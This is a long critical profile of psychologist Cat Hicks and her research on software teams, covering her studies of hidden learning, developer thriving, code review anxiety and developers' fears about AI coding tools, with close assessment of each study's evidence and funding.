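# Cat Hicks, psychologist of software teams: her career, research and public writing

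## Training and research before the lab, 2009 to 2022

Cat Hicks (in full Catherine M. Hicks) is an American psychologist who studies how software developers learn and work together. She runs Catharsis, a research consultancy. For her doctoral research, she asked children aged three to eleven when people admit to having failed and when they keep quiet about it. About a decade later, she asked engineers at large technology companies similar questions.

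Several software terms come up throughout her work. The developers on a team share one body of source code, the codebase, and a newcomer has to work with code that other people wrote, some of whom may have left. To change the code, a developer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. In code review, colleagues read the proposal, comment on it, and either accept it or ask for changes. The purpose is to catch mistakes and spread knowledge, but colleagues are also judging a developer's work, which is what interests a psychologist. Developer experience is a wider term for how developers perceive the tools, processes and people around their work, and how these affect them.

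### Children and the hiding of failure

Hicks did her doctorate at UC San Diego from 2009 to 2014, according to the timeline she gives on the Catharsis site. The timeline lists the degree as "Empirical Psychology", while the site's banner puts "Computational Social Science" beside "PhD", which may refer to her field rather than the title of the degree. UC San Diego's *Psychology* catalogue entry describes a doctorate in the Department of Psychology with "broad training in experimental psychology", and the university now calls the programme the Experimental Psychology PhD.

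Her dissertation, *Children's Beliefs about the Disclosure of Performance Information in the Classroom*, reports seven experiments. Hicks told children short stories about characters who had done well or badly, then asked whether the characters would tell a classmate, ask for help, or keep it to themselves. Children aged three to six expected people to reveal success more readily than failure, and the older children in that group expected less disclosure of either kind. Children also predicted less openness when the classmates in the story were unsupportive. Among Chinese pupils, however, nine- to eleven-year-olds were more likely than six- and seven-year-olds to reveal a failure.

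A journal article on the same question, *Young children's beliefs about self-disclosure of performance failure and success* (2015), covers two experiments with 252 children aged three to seven and reports the same pattern. It frames disclosure as a trade-off, since admitting failure can bring people help but can also hurt their reputation. The experiments measured what children expect of fictional characters, not what children do in class. Still, Hicks kept two ideas from them. People look for signs of whether it is safe to admit a mistake, and when the signs are bad, they hide their learning. In an interview with the podcast Software Engineering Unlocked, *Do not punish learning in software engineering teams*, she said that the questions from her work with children kept coming up with adults.

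### Peer feedback, Google and a start-up, 2014 to 2018

Hicks lists a research fellowship at the UC San Diego Design Lab for 2014 to 2017, followed by learning research at Google. The Design Lab work most relevant to software is *Framing Feedback* (Hicks, Pandey and colleagues, 2016), a paper on peer review in online courses, where students grade each other because there are too many of them for the teachers to grade. It reports three experiments on whether the layout of the review task changes the feedback people give.

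In the first, 53 applicants to graduate school reviewed each other's application essays. All of them wrote comments in text boxes, and half also had to rate each part of the essay from 1 to 5. Reviewers who gave ratings offered more explanations for their suggestions (an average of 2.60 against 2.03) and more praise. Their reviews were also much shorter, and judges who did not know which group a review came from found them less helpful, scoring them 2.36 on a five-point scale against 2.80. The authors suspect that a rating scale leads reviewers to see their job as justifying a grade rather than helping the writer improve.

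In the second experiment, 84 students commented on an invented résumé, either in one large box or in three steps headed layout, language and content. Those who worked in steps said far more about what the résumé's writer was trying to achieve, and raters scored their reviews higher. In the third, 219 online workers reviewed a website design. Those who also saw a rough hand-drawn sketch of it while they wrote made more comments about the site's purpose and the experience of using it (0.61 per review, against 0.34 for those who saw only the finished page). Telling reviewers outright what the designer was aiming for made no measurable difference.

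That last result is perhaps the most suggestive for her later career, because a cue in the setting changed behaviour where a plain statement of the goal did not. The study is limited because research assistants, rather than the people who would have used the feedback, judged its quality, and nobody checked whether the work improved afterwards. The reviewers were also strangers to one another, whereas developers have to keep working with their reviewers.

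Hicks's work at Google is less well documented. According to the Catharsis site, she measured the skill growth of more than 300,000 employees in the company's technical learning programmes, a self-reported figure. In *Predicting knowledge workers' participation in voluntary learning with employee characteristics*, Hicks (2018) analysed who takes part in optional training at work and argued that employers could use personnel data to make learning visible. Visibility later became a large theme in her research on developers, though there she focused more on learning that training records do not capture.

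Hicks's first job focused on programmers was at Travrse, a start-up backed by the investment firm Precursor Ventures, where she was co-founder and head of research in 2017 and 2018. By her account, the company used cognitive science to design a tool that helped developers navigate unfamiliar code faster. Her 2022 interview study began from the same situation, a developer facing code that somebody else wrote.

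### Catharsis and Khan Academy, 2019 to 2021

Hicks founded the consultancy Catharsis in 2019. Explaining on Software Engineering Unlocked why she had left the academic path, she said that the opportunities available, not the quality of anyone's work, make it hard to succeed in academia. She also wanted to be part social scientist and part data scientist, a job that did not seem to exist. The consultancy's early projects had little to do with software teams. In one, Catharsis looked for evidence that a design change in a language game had helped children learn more. In another, it used surveys to help a small nonprofit show how community members were helping relatives and friends decide about the COVID vaccine.

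In 2020 and 2021 she was also a senior research scientist at Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online. According to her own site, her published research from this period was funded by the Gates Foundation and covered more than three million learners. In one publicly available study from these years, *Use of Khan Academy Official SAT Practice and SAT Achievement*, Weatherholtz, Grimaldi and colleagues (2020) examined whether students who used Khan Academy's free practice tool did better on the SAT, the American college admission test. Hicks was the third of nine authors and is listed as having contributed equally with the second.

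The team linked practice records to test scores for more than half a million students, following each from a preliminary test to the first SAT. Students who practised for six hours or more scored 21 points higher than students who had not used the tool. The difference was 39 points for those who also followed at least one of what the team called best practices, such as taking a full-length practice test or following the tool's recommendations. About 8% of the sample both practised for six hours and followed a best practice.

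Because the students chose how much to practise, the study cannot separate the effect of the tool from other differences between students who practised for six hours and those who did not. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that were recorded. Outside experts read the report, but it was published without blind peer review. Khan Academy does not overstate the strength of this evidence. Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains* classes the study as correlational, the lowest of its three grades of evidence. The study is relevant to Hicks's later work because it examined how students practised as well as for how long, and she later complained that software teams count output and miss the learning behind it.

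### "It's Like Coding in the Dark"

*"It's Like Coding in the Dark": The need for learning cultures within coding teams*, published in 2022, made Hicks well known among developers. No client had commissioned the study. Hicks explained on Software Engineering Unlocked that Catharsis could occasionally invest in work "for the field", and that this was one such project.

She interviewed 25 full-time developers, most of them at big technology companies, ranging from juniors to a couple of people who led engineering at their organisations. Each session had two parts, according to her slides, *It's Like Coding in the Dark*. In one, she asked about collaboration, feedback and review, and barriers to learning. In the other, the developer worked on a real task and talked out loud while Hicks watched. She had asked people to bring a recent problem that involved understanding someone else's code. Some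 brought a whole codebase at a new employer, and others brought part of a familiar codebase that they had never worked on. She did a thematic analysis of the more than 30 hours of conversation, a method in which a researcher marks transcript passages that deal with the same thing and groups them into themes.

Hicks heard most about concealment. Developers spent long stretches testing assumptions, running into dead ends and reminding themselves how things worked, and they hid this from others. Some were sure that nobody else had to look things up again. In her talk *Coding in the Dark* (2022), Hicks remarked how odd it was to hear 25 people say the same thing and then add that nobody else thought so. One engineer told her that colleagues would see documentation and code comments as a warning sign about a person's ability. Another said the team was supposed to comment its code, but less than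 10 percent was well commented. A junior developer kept watching senior ones to learn what an engineer is supposed to sound like. The talk's title comes from a participant quoted at more length in Understand Legacy Code's *It's like coding in the dark!* This developer compared the job to sitting in a dark room where someone occasionally comes in, turns on the lights and stares, "like review", and then there is something to defend.

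When the podcast's host suggested that engineers get credit for picking up new technology, Hicks agreed that learning a new language or tool is easy to justify. People hid their learning about the team's own code, such as why a colleague had made a certain trade-off or whether the program still matched its written design.

She derived the idea of learning debt from these accounts. The name plays on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later work slower. Learning debt builds up where developers must learn to do the job but their surroundings discourage it. She describes it as a cycle with three stages, and in her talks she illustrates it with an imaginary junior engineer. The engineer asks for pair programming, in which two people write code together, and hears that it is a waste of time. She then works through the codebase alone, learns a good deal, and begins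 to write notes for the next person to join. When she mentions the notes at code review, a busy senior colleague dismisses them. She abandons the notes, stops making suggestions and starts to imitate the senior engineers. The next newcomer finds no notes and a slightly more guarded team.

Hicks attributes this to what she calls performance culture, in which people come to feel that only visible output counts. The opposite is a learning culture, where people share what they learn, admit what they do not know and have time to improve. In her report, she insists that developers who fail to document their work are responding sensibly to what the team rewards, rather than being lazy or careless. The same trade-off between help and reputation appears in her work with children.

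The 25 interviews are good evidence that the experience exists and that it occurs at well-funded companies and among senior people as well as beginners. The observed tasks add to this evidence, because Hicks could watch people do the kind of work they said they usually hid. She found the cycle "almost ubiquitous" in her sample, but that does not show how common it is among developers in general. She said the group was "not intended to be a representative sample". Asking people to bring a problem with someone else's code also made stories of struggle more likely.

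The third stage has the weakest support. Hicks interviewed individuals about their own working lives and did not follow whole teams over months, so the claim that one person's silence wears down the next person's learning is a reasonable inference. The interviews also did not measure what learning debt does to a team's speed or quality. Thematic analysis depends on the analyst, and Hicks had spent her doctorate on why people hide failure. These limits don't make the idea wrong, but they left it a hypothesis that needed a larger study with proper measures. Hicks told the podcast that follow-up surveys would be "really, really fun to work on".

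Hicks joined Pluralsight, a company that sells online technical training, between the spring and early autumn of 2022. Pluralsight also owned Flow, a product that analyses the records developers leave as they work. Hicks recalled on Modern CTO's *How to Thrive, Belong, and Lead in the Tech World* that Flow's general manager had contacted her about building a research team. Mind the Product places her recruitment directly after the open-access study she had funded herself, which suggests a link but does not prove one. On 26 May, Wilson (2022), in *Cat Hicks on Fostering a Learning Culture*, still listed her as principal consultant at Catharsis. In September, giving the talk *It's like coding in the dark* (2022) at the Strange Loop software conference, she introduced herself as director of Pluralsight's Developer Insights Lab, later the Developer Success Lab. Pluralsight's podcast episode *It's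 like coding in the dark with Cat Hicks* (2022) presented the study in December.

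## Founding the Developer Success Lab and the Developer Thriving study, 2022 to 2024

Hicks's lab was attached to Pluralsight Flow, which grew out of an earlier tool called GitPrime. Flow, which the company calls a "software delivery intelligence platform", produces reports for engineering teams and their managers, mainly from code changes and tickets (a team's records of tasks and their completion). Hicks said on Modern CTO that no single metric captures everything important about software engineering, and that the numbers help most when a team looks at them together and agrees with how they are used.

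When the lab closed in 2025, Hicks described her proposal to Pluralsight as a "moonshot idea" to do rigorous, open research on software teams and change how developers and their employers understood themselves. The proposal had little to do with the company's product. She had told her new colleagues that they would know they were doing it right when developers said so.

### A research lab inside a software company

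Carol Lee, the Developer Success Lab's principal scientist, described it in RedMonk's *Clinical Psychology, Scientific Rigor, and Developer Success* (2024) as an academic research lab funded by a tech company. The researchers had academic freedom, did no product research and recruited people who were not Pluralsight users. The lab committed to posting its papers as preprints, which anyone can read without a journal subscription, and wrote workbooks to help teams apply the findings. It also ran the Developer Science Review, an annotated collection of other scientists' research for people who build software.

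Lee set up an institutional review board at Pluralsight. Universities use such boards to check research on people for ethical problems. A board must approve each study before it starts, and any later changes to the plan. The law did not require one here, and most company research consists of simple surveys that a board would readily approve. But Lee wanted to ask developers about anxiety and job security, and to run experiments, which carry more risk. The board's rules also kept the raw data away from Pluralsight and stopped the researchers from collecting IP addresses. Lee valued having other people check her plans. A board had once pointed out that she should warn participants before asking about sensitive topics, because she asked about them so often that she had stopped noticing they were sensitive.

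Hicks reports on the Catharsis site that women, non-binary developers and developers of colour make up more than 30% of the participants in her research programmes, compared with the roughly 2% she considers typical of large developer surveys. The lab did not pay its participants. She told the data-science software company Posit (2025) that the lab emailed them research-based career guidance as soon as they finished a survey. The guidance probably attracts developers who are already curious about psychology, so even unusually diverse samples could differ from the profession as a whole.

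In *Building For The New Developer*, the slides for a talk on the lab's study of AI-assisted coding, Hicks lists pre-registration among the study's rules. This means that the researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. The next rule is "Publish no matter what is found." Together, the two rules make it harder to bury a disappointing result or to invent a hypothesis afterwards that fits the data.

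### The people

Lee has a doctorate in clinical psychology from UMass Boston, according to LeadDev's *Carol Lee*, and trained as a therapist specialising in trauma and anxiety disorders. She then became a professor, and IBHRI's *Carol Lee, PhD* lists an assistant professorship in psychology and counselling at Nevada State University. She told RedMonk that she loved academic life but had tired of telling people that mental health matters when they already agreed, and of journals that charge the public to read research. Through conversations with a friend who wrote software, she noticed how much of the world, including hospitals, runs on code, and how dated the psychology applied to the people writing it was.

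At the lab, Carol Lee rose from senior research scientist to principal scientist. She mainly contributed clinical methods for changing what people experience at work as well as measuring it. She led the lab's study of code review anxiety and drew *Thriving Blobs*, a webcomic about the lab's research. She is now a research fellow at the Integrated Behavioral Health Research Institute, a role she also held while at Pluralsight. WesternU's page *Carol Lee, PhD* lists her as an affiliate researcher.

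Morgan Ramsey, also a senior research scientist, helped lead the interviews and focus groups. Hicks, who calls herself a word person, said on Modern CTO that Lee and Ramsey had pushed her to put diagrams in the reports. Kristen Foster-Marks, a senior software engineer, interviewed working developers for Pluralsight about whether the lab's ideas matched their experience. One of them, Kathy, found the principles intuitive but said they can be the first thing a struggling team drops. Ana Hevesi co-wrote a theory paper with Hicks. John Flournoy was the lead author of the lab's study of cycle time, the time between opening and closing a ticket, and Maggie Wu was a co-author.

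### Four factors and 1,282 developers

In its first large project, the lab studied what kind of team environment goes with productive work. It published a report in March 2023 and followed it with white papers on visibility and metrics. Wilson (2023), in *New Research on What Drives Developer Productivity*, called the report "important, insightful work". The peer-reviewed account, *Developer Thriving* (Hicks, Lee and Ramsey, 2024), appeared in the magazine *IEEE Software* a year after the report. Hicks, Lee and Ramsey tested their framework on 1,282 full-time developers in more than twelve industries and found that it predicted how productive the developers said they were. Alongside the survey, the lab held more than 15 hours of interviews and focus groups, according to Pluralsight's *Developer Thriving*.

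The team drew the framework's four factors from existing research on learning and problem-solving, then wrote its own questions. Agency is a developer's sense of having a say in how their team defines and measures success. One item, which Hicks quotes in Pluralsight's *Developer Agency* (2024), reads "I have a voice in how we are defining success". To measure belonging, she explained in LeadDev's *Why support and belonging are the final key to developer thriving* (2023), the survey asked whether teams celebrated developers, let them grow and supported them after mistakes. It also asked whether people felt they belonged with all their identities and experiences.

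Lee defined the other two in the slides for a talk, *Developer Thriving* (2023). Learning culture means roughly what it did in Hicks's interview study, with an emphasis on whether the team celebrates learning, including from mistakes. Self-efficacy, which the lab pairs with motivation, means believing that one can do the work and solve its problems, and being able to see tangible progress.

Lee contrasted this with developer satisfaction, the more usual target. She argued that satisfaction can mean only that developers find their jobs tolerable, and that companies try to raise it with branded gifts and games. Hicks told Posit that a high average can also hide a minority for whom things are going badly.

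Lee's slides present the statistics most clearly. She used regression, a method for estimating how well one quantity predicts another, to predict self-rated productivity from the thriving score. The standardised coefficient was 0.44, so developers one standard deviation higher on thriving rated their productivity 0.44 of a standard deviation higher on average. Thriving accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity ratings, a respectable result for a psychological survey. The reported test, F(1, 559) = 128.5, implies that the calculation included about 561 people, fewer than half of the 1,282. Lee doesn't explain the difference on the slides.

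She also fitted a serial mediation model, which arranges correlated measures into a chain and estimates the strength of each link. The chain runs from healthy use of metrics (numbers that a team chooses to suit its own work), to visibility, to thriving, to productivity. Visibility here means that the right people can see a developer's technical work and that they value it. The three links measure 0.32, 0.65 and 0.24, and multiplying them gives the strength of the whole chain:

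0.32 × 0.65 × 0.24 ≈ 0.05

That effect is very small, although statistically significant, which only means that an effect of exactly zero is implausible. By the same arithmetic, the path from visibility through thriving to productivity comes to 0.16. Visibility also has a separate link to productivity, which Hicks (2023) puts at 0.14 in *Where we're going wrong with Developer Productivity*. The link between visibility and thriving is by far the strongest, so developers who felt that colleagues saw and valued their work also tended to report a good environment generally.

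Pluralsight reports no large differences in thriving scores by years of coding, type of engineering role or industry, and takes this as a sign that the measures suit many kinds of software work. Similar averages fit that interpretation but do not prove it, because two groups can reach the same score while understanding a question differently. Hicks says on the Catharsis site that the team also tested the measures across race, gender, country and industry.

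### Managers and invisible work

The project's most quoted result also concerns visibility. In Pluralsight's *How Visibility Leads to Higher Performing Teams and Better Business Outcomes*, 90% of managers agreed that making their teams' work visible was a key part of their job, while 24% of developers thought that their managers and teammates had the right level of visibility into their work. The two groups answered different questions, and a manager who thinks the task is important may also know that they do it badly. ShiftMag's *Dr. Cat Hicks on Why Developers Feel Anxious At Work* reports that managers believe they do make the work visible and that developers disagree, which is a stronger claim than the original figures support.

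Many managers told the researchers that they felt responsible for everything and expected to have all the information, which they didn't have, and they often reported high stress and anxiety. On Modern CTO, Hicks advised managers to pass on and amplify what their developers know instead of trying to generate every answer themselves. She suggested starting by asking each person what success means to them. One of her researchers had told a manager and a developer at a conference that she studied how people think about success, and the two realised that they had never discussed it.

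Hicks also presented a sample of 465 in her 2023 slides. On the Catharsis site, she describes a separate study, *Change Agents*, of how 465 experienced engineering managers pushed for better practices on their teams.

### Does thriving cause productivity?

The title of the March 2023 report says that the four factors "drive" productivity, and one of Lee's slides says that thriving "directly" increases it. The evidence supports only the more careful wording later used in *IEEE Software*, that the framework is "predictive of" self-reported productivity.

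The survey measured the team environment and productivity at the same time, using the same person's answers for both, so it cannot establish that thriving makes developers productive, though it may well do so. A developer who is getting a lot done will also feel capable, attract praise and perhaps find it easier to speak up, which would produce the same results. A third factor, such as a good manager or a company with money to spend, could raise both thriving and productivity. Mood could also affect both, since somebody having a bad month is likely to rate everything lower. The mediation model has the same limitation, because the researchers chose the order of its steps and the data cannot confirm that order. The definitions also overlap somewhat, since seeing tangible progress is part of the self-efficacy factor and is close to what many people mean by feeling productive.

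The host of Modern CTO, a former software engineer, asked Hicks how she could tell from a survey that a team was good at solving problems. She replied that the social sciences have built measures which people answer accurately, and that people are good at judging concrete matters, such as whether they would speak up if their team was being measured wrongly. She pointed to DORA, a well-known research programme on software delivery that also relies heavily on surveys. In her writing, she also argues that supposedly objective measures mislead too. In *Developer Agency* she describes a leader who tightens the rules on when engineers must be at their keyboards and sees activity rise dramatically, but later realises that people are working on the wrong things.

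This is a good defence of asking developers about their environment. It is a weaker defence of asking about their productivity, because people have reasons to flatter themselves and may not know how their work turned out. Hicks also told the host that such questions work best when many people answer them over time, with several questions on each subject. The Thriving survey reached many people, but only once. Hicks also distinguishes brittle productivity, which looks fine until something goes wrong, from resilient productivity, which holds up over the long term. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a single survey, because it does not follow anyone through a crisis.

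Hicks seems to accept much of this. She told Posit that the project was "really scrappy, really observational" and that the survey needed more items. She was proud of the project as a way of "planting a flag" for the view that more things matter to developers' productivity than the industry usually discusses. When a listener asked whether she had tested ways of getting teams to share information, she said she wished she had been able to.

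### Who paid for it

Pluralsight, which sells the measurement software Flow, paid for research that found developers benefit from measurement. In the same project, 87% of developers believed in the benefits of metrics, but only 20–30% said their team consistently used them at team level. In its summary of the third white paper, Pluralsight claims that more measurement "leads to positive outcomes", including a greater sense of value, more empathy and more self-compassion. On the Modern CTO podcast, Hicks discussed the low use of metrics and then how Flow could help.

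The commercial ties went further than funding, and a finding that thriving had no connection with productivity would have been hard to sell. LeadDev marks her four articles on the framework as sponsored by Pluralsight. On the Catharsis site, Hicks credits her years at the company with more than $10 million in "research-driven sales and renewal value", and she told Posit that a large part of her job was fighting for budget and arguing that research brought a return. The survey also became a feature of Flow. *Developer surveys*, a help page from Appfire, which later took over the product, explains how customers can score their own teams on the four factors and receive recommendations from the lab.

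The lab's rules are a serious answer to part of this. Free publication exposed the work to criticism, and peer reviewers examined the main paper. In a later study of cycle time, the lab also warned against simplistic benchmarks, a conclusion that a metrics vendor might not welcome. But an ethics board protects participants and has no particular duty to ask whether a conclusion suits the sponsor. There were also exceptions to the rule about recruiting outside the company. Lee and Hicks studied 64 Pluralsight employees at a company hackathon in late 2022, and Hicks told Modern CTO that upcoming research would include Flow data.

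This is a reason to want the study repeated by people with no stake in Flow, though it isn't evidence that anyone distorted the results. Hicks has made a repeat easier by releasing her survey instruments under a licence that lets anyone use them. She has also announced a hub where outsiders will be able to download anonymised data and analyse it themselves.

### Two theories of the team

Hicks also wrote two theory papers in which she tried to explain why a developer's surroundings matter so much. The first, written with Hevesi, is *A Cumulative Culture Theory for Developer Problem-Solving* (2024). Cumulative culture is a term from research on human societies for the way people keep and build on solutions that others found, so that a group ends up with tools no single member could have invented. Hicks and Hevesi argue that software works this way too, and that a developer's speed depends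 heavily on what colleagues and strangers have already solved and passed on. In RedMonk's *Psychology, Technological Innovation, and Why We Need Science* (2025), Hicks contrasted this with the idea of lone geniuses and isolated brains.

Her favourite target is the idea of the "10x developer", who is supposedly ten times as productive as an ordinary one. She traces it to a small 1968 laboratory study that Fred Brooks quoted uncritically in his influential book *The Mythical Man-Month*. She told Posit that the study judged programmers by how long they spent on a task, even though two people can take the same time with quite different strategies. The study also ignored how much one person's performance varies.

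The theory is uncomfortable for managers because it implies that a team accumulating knowledge "looks worse before it looks better", as Hicks put it, while people make visible mistakes and chase dead ends. This would help to explain why the developers in her 2022 interviews hid their learning. It also makes the theory hard to check in the short run, since a team that is exploring can look the same as one that is floundering for months.

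*Psychological Affordances and Developer Experience* examines why the same improvement can succeed in one company and fail in another. Affordances are what a setting makes possible for the people in it, and psychological affordances include the signals they use to judge whether they can learn, belong and succeed there. Hicks borrows a seed-and-soil metaphor from the psychologists Walton and Yeager. A workshop that encourages developers to ask questions is a seed, and their workplace is the soil. If senior engineers sneer at questions in code review the following week, the workshop will have little effect, however well it was designed.

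A poor company culture could become an excuse for every failed programme. To avoid that, researchers would have to measure a company's culture before the programme starts and predict where it will work. The Developer Thriving survey could supply part of that measurement, since it covers learning culture, belonging and self-efficacy, the affordances that Hicks called essential, according to ShiftMag.

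## The lab's studies of code review, AI and delivery speed, 2023 to 2025

The Developer Thriving survey showed that a good team environment and productive work tend to go together, but the lab had only asked questions. For its study of code review, it also tested an intervention. In *Understanding and effectively mitigating code review anxiety*, published in *Empirical Software Engineering*, Lee and Hicks (2024) set out to explain why developers dread code review and to test whether one short workshop could help. In two other studies, the lab surveyed developers about AI-assisted coding and analysed a year of tickets from 216 organisations.

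### Why developers avoid code review

Code review anxiety is a fear of judgment and criticism while giving or receiving a review. Lee explained in Stack Overflow's *What can devs do about code review anxiety?* (2024) that reviewers who approve faulty code may feel responsible for the fault, and that senior developers feel pressure to have every answer. Some developers pretend not to have seen a review request, while others put reviews off or "rubber stamp" changes, approving them without reading them properly. When one workshop participant admitted to leaving reviews until Friday, many others nodded or laughed awkwardly.

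Lee adapted her model from research on social anxiety, as she explained on Changelog's *Code review anxiety*. The model starts with three beliefs. Cost bias means overestimating how bad a poor outcome would be, as when a developer thinks one mistake will end their career. Probability bias means overestimating how likely a poor outcome is. Low anxiety self-efficacy means believing you can't cope with the anxious feeling itself.

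The researchers tested the model with path analysis, which estimates the strength of several links between measures at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Code Review Anxiety* (Lee, Hicks and Foster-Marks, 2024) associates cost bias and low anxiety self-efficacy with more anxiety, and more anxiety with more avoidance. It does not list probability bias among these beliefs, so expecting to make a mistake may matter less than believing one could not cope with it. The diagram in Lee's slides, *Using Clinical Science to Tackle Code Review Anxiety* (2024), has four statistically significant links, with moderate coefficients between 0.27 and 0.42 in absolute value.

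Avoiding a review brings immediate relief, but Lee argues that it makes the anxiety worse over time. One of Changelog's hosts suggested that frequent reviews might cure it, because people get used to judgment. Lee agreed that this happens to some people. Others submit a pull request and refuse to think about what comes next, and they can be as anxious the hundredth time as the first.

She also rejects the common advice that anxious developers will grow out of their anxiety or should write better code. The developers in her research had between 1 and 65 years of experience, so experience does not reliably cure the anxiety, though this does not show that junior and senior developers feel it equally often.

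### A workshop for 59 developers

In the conference talk *Code Review Anxiety*, Lee (2024) illustrated the workshop with a mistake of her own. When she was new to GitHub, the website where many teams store and review code, she pasted in about a thousand lines of analysis code. After editing her own copy, she pasted the whole thing in again and announced her success to an entire company channel. Her manager sent kind feedback, but Lee immediately thought that the manager regretted hiring someone so incompetent.

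The workshop used cognitive behavioural techniques, which therapists use to help people notice and question the thoughts behind their anxiety. Participants first learned to recognise their anxiety and calm its physical symptoms, since someone who is hyperventilating cannot reason about a code review. They then wrote down their anxious thoughts and looked for "thinking traps", such as mind reading or treating one mistake as proof of general failure. Lee asked herself whether she was certain her thought was true, whether she would hold another beginner to the same standard, and whether a mistake really meant incompetence. She replaced her anxious thought with the thought that everyone makes mistakes while learning. Finally, participants practised engaging with reviews instead of putting them off.

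The lab used an open call to recruit developers who had code review anxiety and wanted help with it. The researchers randomly assigned 59 of them to the workshop or a waiting list. Because anxiety rises and falls by itself, they needed the waiting list to show how much it would have changed without the workshop. Lee taught the workshop in a single Zoom session. The Developer Success Lab's *Code Review Anxiety Workbook* lists the session as 90 minutes long, but Lee told Changelog that it took about two hours.

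Anxiety fell in the workshop group but hardly changed in the control group. Workshop participants also gained more confidence that they could manage their anxiety, and became kinder to themselves about mistakes. In her talk and slides, Lee does not quantify these changes or say how long they lasted. The duration matters because her model predicts that anxiety will return if people go back to avoiding reviews.

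Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the Thriving survey, but it does not show which part of the workshop worked. People on a waiting list know they have not had the treatment yet, and people who have just spent a friendly session with a psychologist may report feeling better because they expect to. Being with other people may also have helped as much as the technique. One participant had "never felt so seen", and several stayed on the call for another 20 minutes. Comparing the workshop with an ordinary group discussion could separate the effect of the technique from that of the company. It would also help to show whether the free workbook, which a developer can work through alone, has the same effect as the live session it came from.

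Lee told Stack Overflow that her evidence on productivity was largely self-reported and that she had not measured slowdowns or effects on the software. Her trial therefore does not show whether calmer developers review code sooner or better. She cited earlier research that found more delays and less trust on teams whose members avoid reviews.

The workshop is also slightly at odds with the rest of Hicks's work. Hicks usually explains what developers do by what their teams reward, whereas the workshop teaches individuals to correct their own thoughts. That is reasonable when the thoughts are wrong, but a developer whose reviewers really are contemptuous needs different reviewers. Lee seems well aware of this, and told Stack Overflow, "It's not imposter syndrome if everyone's being mean to you." The workbook therefore also covers how to ask for and give feedback. Lee suggests that developers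 say which part of a change they feel unsure about, and that reviewers add one sentence recognising the work.

On the Catharsis site, Hicks makes two stronger claims about the study. She lists avoidance among the things the training significantly reduced, although in the talk and slides Lee reports improvements only in anxiety, self-efficacy and self-compassion. She also writes that code review anxiety "drives a 40% increase in avoidance of technical problem-solving". That figure may be a misreading of the standardised coefficient of 0.42 in Lee's diagram, which does not mean that anxious developers avoid 40% more work. The trial also did not test whether anxiety causes avoidance, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to be anxious.

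### AI skill threat

In its largest survey, the lab asked how developers were coping with AI tools that write code. The preprint, *The New Developer*, uses "AI skill threat" to mean developers' fear that the move to AI-assisted coding will soon make their existing skills obsolete. In her 2024 slides, *Why the psychological science of software teams unlocks the future*, Hicks illustrates the term with developers' worries that others won't see them fairly, that they won't change their skills fast enough, and that they will lose what they love in their work.

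She reported that 43% of more than 2,400 professional developers showed AI skill threat. Pluralsight's *The New Developer Research Paper*, a later summary of more than 3,000 developers, puts the share at 43–45%. The lab recruited in more than twelve industries. The percentage depends partly on where researchers draw the line between worried and not worried, so comparisons between groups of developers are more informative than the overall figure.

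Developers who believed that success in software takes innate brilliance reported more AI skill threat, as did those who believed strongly in competition. Hicks took the idea about brilliance from research on academic disciplines, which found that fields that place more weight on raw talent tend to have fewer women. In a "contest culture", team members have to keep proving themselves against each other. The lab's mediation model links brilliance beliefs and contest culture to feeling like an impostor, and links all three to AI skill threat. The reasoning is that when developers see ability as a fixed gift they must constantly demonstrate, a tool that can produce code threatens their standing as well as their workload, while developers who see the job as learning can treat the tool as one more thing to learn.

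Developers on teams with a learning culture and a sense of belonging, two of the Developer Thriving factors, reported feeling less threatened. They also rated their own productivity and their team's effectiveness higher. As with the earlier survey, these results do not establish cause and effect. Fear may lead developers to see colleagues as rivals, or impending job cuts could cause both fear and competition.

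The survey also found gaps between groups:

| Group | What the lab found |
|---|---|
| Racially minoritised developers | Nearly twice as much AI skill threat, and lower ratings of AI code quality, but stronger plans to learn AI-assisted coding |
| Women and LGBTQ+ developers | Weaker plans to learn AI-assisted coding, and more reports that their team's AI adoption left them out |
| All developers | 74% planned to learn AI-assisted coding |

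Among racially minoritised developers, 56% had a negative view of the quality of AI output, against 28% of all developers. The 28% figure includes the minoritised developers, so the gap between them and other developers is wider than these numbers show. They were more fearful, but also highly confident in their coding ability and keen to learn. Their low opinion of AI-written code may have been accurate at the time, and their fear may have been a realistic guess about whom employers will value once a tool does part of the work. The survey didn't test either explanation.

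### What the AI survey can support now

Hicks's 2024 slides use GitHub Copilot as the example of a generative coding tool, and Copilot was then known mainly for suggesting code as developers typed. So at least the first 2,400 developers answered before agentic coding, in which an AI system carries out a whole task in several steps, became common in 2025. But on the Catharsis site, Hicks now describes the study as research on "team success during agentic coding". Her theory may well apply to agents, which take over more of the work that developers take pride in. However, the survey recorded reactions to an earlier kind of tool, so the 43% should not be taken as an estimate of how many developers feel threatened today.

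By late 2026, researchers were asking different questions. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri and Houck (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. In the answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, mainly building for AI agents and directing them. The answers show how far the job has moved from accepting or rejecting suggested lines of code. They do not show that AI skill threat has faded, because the question invited positive answers and all the developers worked for one company that sells AI tools.

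Choudhuri and Houck also found that developers were writing down their unspoken knowledge as context and standards to guide the AI. Developers Hicks interviewed in 2022 had avoided writing such knowledge down for colleagues because it might look like weakness. Writing it down for an AI may carry less risk to a developer's reputation, but nobody has tested this.

The same site gives prospective clients two figures that should be read with caution. The first is a 40–50% drop in both AI skill threat and code review anxiety for teams that go through "evidence-based behavioral interventions". For code review anxiety, the intervention was the workshop. For AI skill threat, the site's own summary of the study instead attributes a halving of threat rates to learning culture and belonging. That result comes from comparing developers who answered a survey differently, and the researchers did not test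 whether introducing a learning culture reduced the threat developers felt.

The lab tried a small intervention on AI skill threat. Its toolkit, Pluralsight's *Generative-AI Adoption Toolkit*, adapts two software rituals, the hackathon (a short burst of collaborative building) and the post-mortem (a meeting to examine what went wrong). Pluralsight's *AI in Software Development* describes a pilot with three of the company's software teams. Each held a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Afterwards, developers rated their team's learning culture more highly. That is encouraging, but a pilot with three teams at the lab's sponsor cannot support a claim that threat falls by 40–50%.

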